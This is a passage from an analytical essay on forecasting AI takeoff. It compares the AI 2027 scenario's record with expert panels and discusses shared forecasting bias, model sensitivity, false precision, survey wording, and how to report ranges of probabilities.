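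These forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their performance doesn't show that a panel should consist of people who take fast progress seriously, because within the survey, those who expected such AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. The shorter forecasting period probably explains their performance better. They forecast one year ahead, and many of them could take account of results from OpenAI's o3 model, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament had to forecast two or three years ahead, from before the release of ChatGPT.

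### The pace of *AI 2027*

The panels' record looks worse when compared with that of one small team. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made checkable numerical predictions. The team graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), estimating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

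In February 2026, the overall figure was about 0.65. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind, with a score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. The estimated effect of AI on research speed was also behind, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the effect at the start of the scenario.

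The grade depends on how one combines the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The 0.65 figure comes from averaging within each category first, so computing power counts only once. Averaging the individual predictions gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84.

The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching takeoff would take about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), so it would begin in late 2027. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028.

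By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, AI's effect on the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. This quantity had been the furthest behind, and the reversal shows how uncertain its measurement is. Revenue was also well ahead by then. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading AI company in the scenario.

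This is an impressive record for a scenario that many readers considered extreme, and it is evidence against deferring to a panel's median simply because it is a median. It is weaker evidence for relying on one model, because the scenario also drew on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback, and its timelines model turned out to contain serious errors. The scenario's authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. The scenario describes one path without probabilities, so nobody can score it by the same rules as a panel. The record also reflects a selection effect, since people are more likely to keep discussing a bold scenario if it does well. Most importantly, the part that depends most on a theory of takeoff is set in 2027 and remains untested.

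On time horizons, the scenario's pace was too fast. A central path at that pace from the April 2025 timelines model reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The expert panel's median was 3.4 hours. In October, Todd thought that his own forecast of six hours was on track. If six hours is right, the panel was too low by a factor of 1.8 and the scenario's path too high by a factor of 20. Their geometric mean, about 20 hours, would be too high by a factor of 3.4. As with the Brier scores, the combination beats the average member but loses to the best one. (The comparison favours the panel, which made its forecast a year later.)

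### Errors that everyone shares

Combining the scenario with the panel helps a little on time horizons because one was too high and the other too low. When every forecast is wrong in the same direction, pooling can't correct it:

expected squared error of the average = (shared bias)² + variance of the average

Suppose forecasters are on average three years too late, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of four years. A single forecaster's typical error is the square root of 3² + 4², or five years. The average of 100 forecasts has a typical error of about three years, and adding more forecasters would not bring it below three.

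The average would also look much more accurate than it is. Judging by the spread of the individual forecasts, it would seem accurate to within about 0.4 years, because the spread doesn't reflect the bias they share.

Todd's review of his own forecasts shows how such a bias can arise. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or slow to the older trend, and many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. He also misread test scores. When AI is improving steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. Other forecasters looked at the same few charts, so many of them could have made both mistakes.

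Taking the median can make this worse, because it ignores how extreme the outlying forecasts are. The panel's forecasts were far below those of AI company leaders, whom many people suspected of exaggerating. Todd found that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that events they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. They may have had inside information, which a median would largely discard. But a median would also have limited their influence if they had been exaggerating, and nobody could have been sure in advance whether they were.

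A forecaster could try to correct for the bias by moving every panel forecast about AI towards faster progress. That is reasonable for next year's test scores, although the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified is a reason not to move them very far. It is much less clearly reasonable for the period after AI automates research, because forecasters underestimated progress while companies were rapidly adding computing power, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips.

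### How far the record applies to takeoff

Most of the evidence for combining forecasts comes from forecasters who repeatedly made similar predictions and soon learned the results. The teams in the COVID-19 Hub, for example, could correct their models every week. Takeoff may happen only once, and by the time its speed is clear, it may be too late to revise the models.

The 2022 tournament also gives no basis for choosing whose long-term forecasts to trust, because accuracy on the short-term questions that had resolved had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises a related problem with AI forecasters. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers don't yet know how much of this skill remains on less ordinary ones, such as what would happen if some other event happened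 first. Forecasts of takeoff are usually of this kind, because they assume that AI has already automated research.

The guarantee about Brier scores applies to takeoff because it is arithmetic and holds for a single event. A forecaster who cannot tell which takeoff model is best should expect a lower (better) score from mixing them than from picking one at random. This doesn't guarantee the Hub's stronger result, in which the ensemble beat every member. That result required models whose errors differed from week to week, and an equation for research shared by the takeoff models would produce the same error in all of them.

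In METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This meant that effective compute would have to grow as much within two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

Both groups then answered again on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, and their medians became 20.5% and 18%. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will reach that level, and less about what would follow. Averaging the original forecasts to about 14% would have hidden this. The sample was very small, and on some questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few more people could easily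 change the medians. But the result suggests that seeing AI outperform researchers on such projects would bring the two groups' takeoff forecasts closer together, long before anyone could score them.

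## How precise should a forecast of takeoff be?

Forecasters usually give an exact number, such as a 57% chance or a date of November 2027, whether they use one model, a mixture or a panel. The number of meaningful digits depends on how much small errors in the inputs change the answer, and in models of takeoff they can change it enormously.

### How small errors grow

The simple growth equation shows this. Let A start at 1 and let k be 0.693 per year (the natural logarithm of 2), so that A doubles every year if the growth exponent p is exactly 1.

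| Years | A, if p is 0.8 | A, if p is 1 | A, if p is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 370 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |

The highest and lowest curves are only about 10% apart after one year, but after seven years the highest is 1.5 million times the lowest. With p at 1.2, A becomes infinite after about 7.2 years, so even rounding k changes the result at seven years. The full value of the logarithm gives 44 million, while a k of exactly 0.693 gives 43 million.

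Nobody can measure p well enough to choose between these curves. Telling them apart in the first year would require knowing A's growth to within about 5%, but published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Different assumptions about how well labour replaces computing power can shift the estimate of p from 0.75 to 1.35. A measured p near 1 is therefore compatible with slowing growth, steady growth or a singularity, and gives little basis for an exact forecast of how far AI will advance in seven years.

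It does support some less ambitious forecasts. The next table shows how long A takes to reach a given level.

| Level of A | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 | 22 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 1 million | 107 years | 20 years | 6.8 years |

A forecaster who knows only that p is between 0.8 and 1.2 can still predict that a tenfold improvement will take about three or four years, but their estimates for a millionfold improvement will span a century.

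### Where false precision comes from

Forecasters often state results more exactly than their knowledge allows, and simulations make this easy. Suppose an analyst treats every p from 0.8 to 1.2 as equally likely and runs the equation thousands of times. The median value of A after seven years is 128, but reporting only the median would hide how widely the results vary. A tenth of the runs end below 36 and another tenth above 12,000. The mean is about 200,000 because a few runs with p close to 1.2 dominate it, and if the analyst extended the range to 1.21, the mean would be infinite.

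Running a model more times reduces only the sampling error. If 57% of 10,000 runs produce a fast takeoff, that error is already about half a percentage point. It measures how well the analyst knows what the model implies, not how well anyone knows what AI will do. Davidson and Houlden, for example, used one equation for all their simulations, and they warn in their paper for Forethought that the model assumes smooth trends and so underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

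Guesses can also seem more credible than they should when they appear beside measurements. Davidson and Houlden describe their evidence openly, but the three main inputs look much alike once they are in the model, whether they were measured or guessed.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | Measured progress in computer vision, then several adjustments by judgement |
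| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | Small surveys, lists of possible gains and a simple formula |
| Room for improvement before software hits a ceiling | A million-fold to 10^16-fold | A rough comparison with human learning, plus guesswork about how far AI could surpass it |

One of those surveys covered only five researchers. Their direct estimates of how much full automation would speed up AI progress averaged a factor of five, which corresponds to software progress becoming ten times as fast. When the interviewer asked about each source of the speed-up separately, their estimates implied that software progress would become 28 times as fast. So a central input to the model nearly triples depending on how the interviewer asks the question.

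Newspapers introduced another kind of error when they reported on the AI Futures Project's new model. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian* and several other outlets compared the year that the group had considered most likely in April 2025 with a median from December. These are different quantities. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2030. A journalist who quoted the first figure in spring and the second in winter would report a three-year delay even if the forecaster had not changed a single number. (The group's forecasts had in fact moved later, but by less than the articles implied.)

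A detailed scenario has to put events on particular dates, which readers can easily mistake for forecasts. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely. This is a good reason to write scenarios with dates, but not to quote the dates as forecasts.

### How the question changes the answer

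*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, shows how much a question's wording can change a forecast. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

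The date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, because machines that can do every task can also do every job made up of those tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may also have imagined companies replacing workers, although the question was only about whether machines could do the work.

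The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by certain years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

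The survey's questions about an intelligence explosion produced a similar spread of answers. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for an explosion, defined as technological progress becoming more than ten times as fast in under five years, was broadly correct. But the median estimate was only 20% for explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming humans at every task, and 10% for AI becoming vastly better than humans in that time. These answers don't contradict each other, because the questions differ, but a writer could quote any of them as "the chance of an intelligence explosion according to AI researchers".

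More exact definitions solve only part of the problem, because the event they define may not be the one that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for the year when most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, using a definition that specifies the level of performance, the share of tasks and the cost. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord defends vaguer milestones, such as AI being able to take over from humanity if its goals were wrong. A forecast for when AI can do 99% of today's remote jobs may depend mostly on how hard the last few jobs are, which has little to do with when the danger begins.

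### Bounds and ranges of probabilities

In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) classifies the ways in which policy analysts produce unwarranted certainty. Two of them are common in debates about takeoff. In "duelling certitudes", analysts make contradictory predictions, each certain given its own assumptions. In "wishful extrapolation", they assume without good reason that what they observed in one setting will hold in another. For example, an analyst might assume that returns to research measured while companies were adding chips will be the same when the stock of chips is fixed.

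Manski objects to false certainty mainly because it harms decisions. *The lure of incredible certitude* (2018) explains that policymakers who believe a prediction is accurate will see no value in further research, or in spreading their efforts across several policies in case the prediction is wrong. Mark Buchanan, who has written about this work, reports that researchers often defend exact predictions by claiming that people decide better when they ignore uncertainty. Manski thinks the real reason is that strong claims get more attention.

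Manski recommends reporting bounds. The analyst starts with weak assumptions, reports the range of answers they allow, and then adds stronger ones to show how much of the conclusion comes from each assumption. The example below uses Davidson and Houlden's median values and the k from the first table, and applies each long-run growth exponent from the start.

| Assumption about labour and compute | Growth exponent p | A after seven years |
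|---|---|---|
| None about how well one replaces the other | 0.75 to 1.35 | 24 to infinite |
| Elasticity of substitution σ of at least 1 | 1.05 to 1.35 | 260 to infinite |
| σ of exactly 1 | 1.05 | 260 |

Only the last row gives a single answer, and that answer depends on the assumption with the least evidence. A reader who sees all three rows can decide how precise a forecast to accept.

The same approach works for probabilities. In the earlier example with forecasts of 5%, 30% and 70%, a forecaster who can't choose between several reasonable sets of weights can report 30–40% instead of 35%. Unlike a range of dates, which can come from a single set of probabilities, a range of probabilities means that the forecaster can't settle on one set.

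A range of probabilities adds nothing for a planner who has to make a single decision now. If every value between 30% and 40% is equally plausible, the planner should act as if the chance were 35%. But the spread matters if the decision can wait. Suppose a precaution costs 8 and would prevent a loss of 20 from a fast takeoff. At 35% it isn't worth taking, and the average loss without it is 7. Suppose also that research could first reveal which of the three models is right, and that they are equally likely. The planner would then take the precaution only if the 70% model was right, and the average loss would fall to 5. The research is therefore worth 2, which can't be calculated from the 35% figure alone. This supports Manski's point about research.

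Forecasts of dates are also more useful when readers can see their spread. Ord calculates from one of Kokotajlo's forecasts that transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord thinks these cases call for very different plans. Long projects can still be worthwhile, because a book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late keeps 80% of its expected value. One reader replied that most people should still focus on early arrival, because their work would make more difference in that case. That may be right, but people can focus their effort on early arrival without narrowing the forecast.

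### What rounding costs

There is good evidence against making forecasts too vague. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. They sorted the probabilities into a few categories, replaced each probability with the midpoint of its category, and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. The table gives the increase in Brier score for the median question.

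| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of equal width | 1.2% | 10% |
| 3 (low, medium and high) | 7.3% | 55% |
| 2 (likely and unlikely) | 22% | 142% |

Rounding reduced accuracy most for the best forecasters. These results are strong evidence against many analysts' claim that world politics is too complex for numerical probabilities. People who want to replace takeoff probabilities with words like "plausible" often make the same argument.

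Words can also mislead. Friedman and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

But the average superforecaster in the study could reliably use only about 11 categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide, which is enough to distinguish 30% from 40% but not 57% from 60%. The loss of accuracy from rounding was also greatest at the extremes. When forecasts were rounded to seven categories, superforecasters' scores worsened by an average of 86% on forecasts below about 15%, but by only 2–7% on forecasts between 29% and 71%. Many published probabilities for a fast takeoff are in that middle range, where rounding loses little accuracy.

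Even this much precision may not carry over to takeoff. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. The superforecasters had earned that status on many earlier questions, whereas nobody has a record of forecasting takeoffs. The results therefore justify using numbers, but not quoting a takeoff probability to the nearest percentage point.

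*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more eager to gather information. However, people who estimated the probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers. Precise forecasts of takeoff may therefore be more dangerous for the modellers who produce them than for their readers.

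### Whether readers trust a range

Forecasters may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop listening. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some people read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the change in trust, measured in standard deviations, for the four experiments combined.

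| Addition to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range reduced trust only a little, and considerably less than a verbal warning did. In one experiment, an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Even this wide range significantly reduced trust in the number only when it appeared without the central estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the *BBC News* website and found that a range around the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust in either the figure or the statisticians.

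Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in a later experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source. Earlier results were more mixed. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges made 25–49% of participants think the source was honest and competent, but 8–20% thought the opposite.

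All of these experiments concerned present facts that official bodies had measured. A takeoff forecast is about the future, its range can span decades, and readers may already distrust the people making it. The results still suggest giving a central estimate with a numerical range rather than relying on a general warning that the future is uncertain. When a reader asked how to explain such forecasts to friends, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This wording gives two dates without presenting either as the predicted arrival date.

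### Rewriting an overprecise claim

Suppose a newspaper reports a 57% chance that AI will make three years of progress in one. That is the unrounded figure from Davidson and Houlden's simulations, but the newspaper leaves out the model behind it and the conditions that model assumes. The model assumes that AI has already taken over all the research at an AI company, that the stock of chips stays fixed, and that nobody pauses to check whether the work is safe or legal.

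A better version must also include other models of the same event. If σ is 0.5, the chance is close to zero, because even unlimited labour would fall far short of the sixfold speed-up in software that the claim requires. If σ is 2.58, as in Whitfill and Wu's baseline, Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast from the start. A 90% chance then seems reasonable, given the uncertainty in the other inputs. The weights below are only illustrative.

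| Case | Weight | Chance of three years in one | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cannot make up for scarce chips | 30% | 0% | 0 points |
| Davidson and Houlden's model | 35% | 60% | 21 points |
| Labour largely replaces chips | 15% | 90% | 13.5 points |
| None of these is right | 20% | 30% | 6 points |

The total is about 40%. Someone more worried about chips might choose weights of 40%, 30% and 10% for the first three cases and get 33%. Weights of 15%, 35% and 30% give 54%. The rewritten claim could then read:

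Suppose AI takes over all the research at a leading AI company, the company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work. There is about a 40% chance that AI will then advance as much in one year as it recently did in three. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about 60%, but other models give from almost zero to 90%, depending on how well AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Reasonable weights on these models give 30–55%. The forecast includes a 20% chance that none of the models is right.

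A headline can leave out the list of models, but it has to keep the condition that AI has taken over the research. If there is a 60% chance of that happening by 2030, and the other conditions hold, the chance that AI takes over the research by 2030 and such a rapid year follows is 24%, not 40%.
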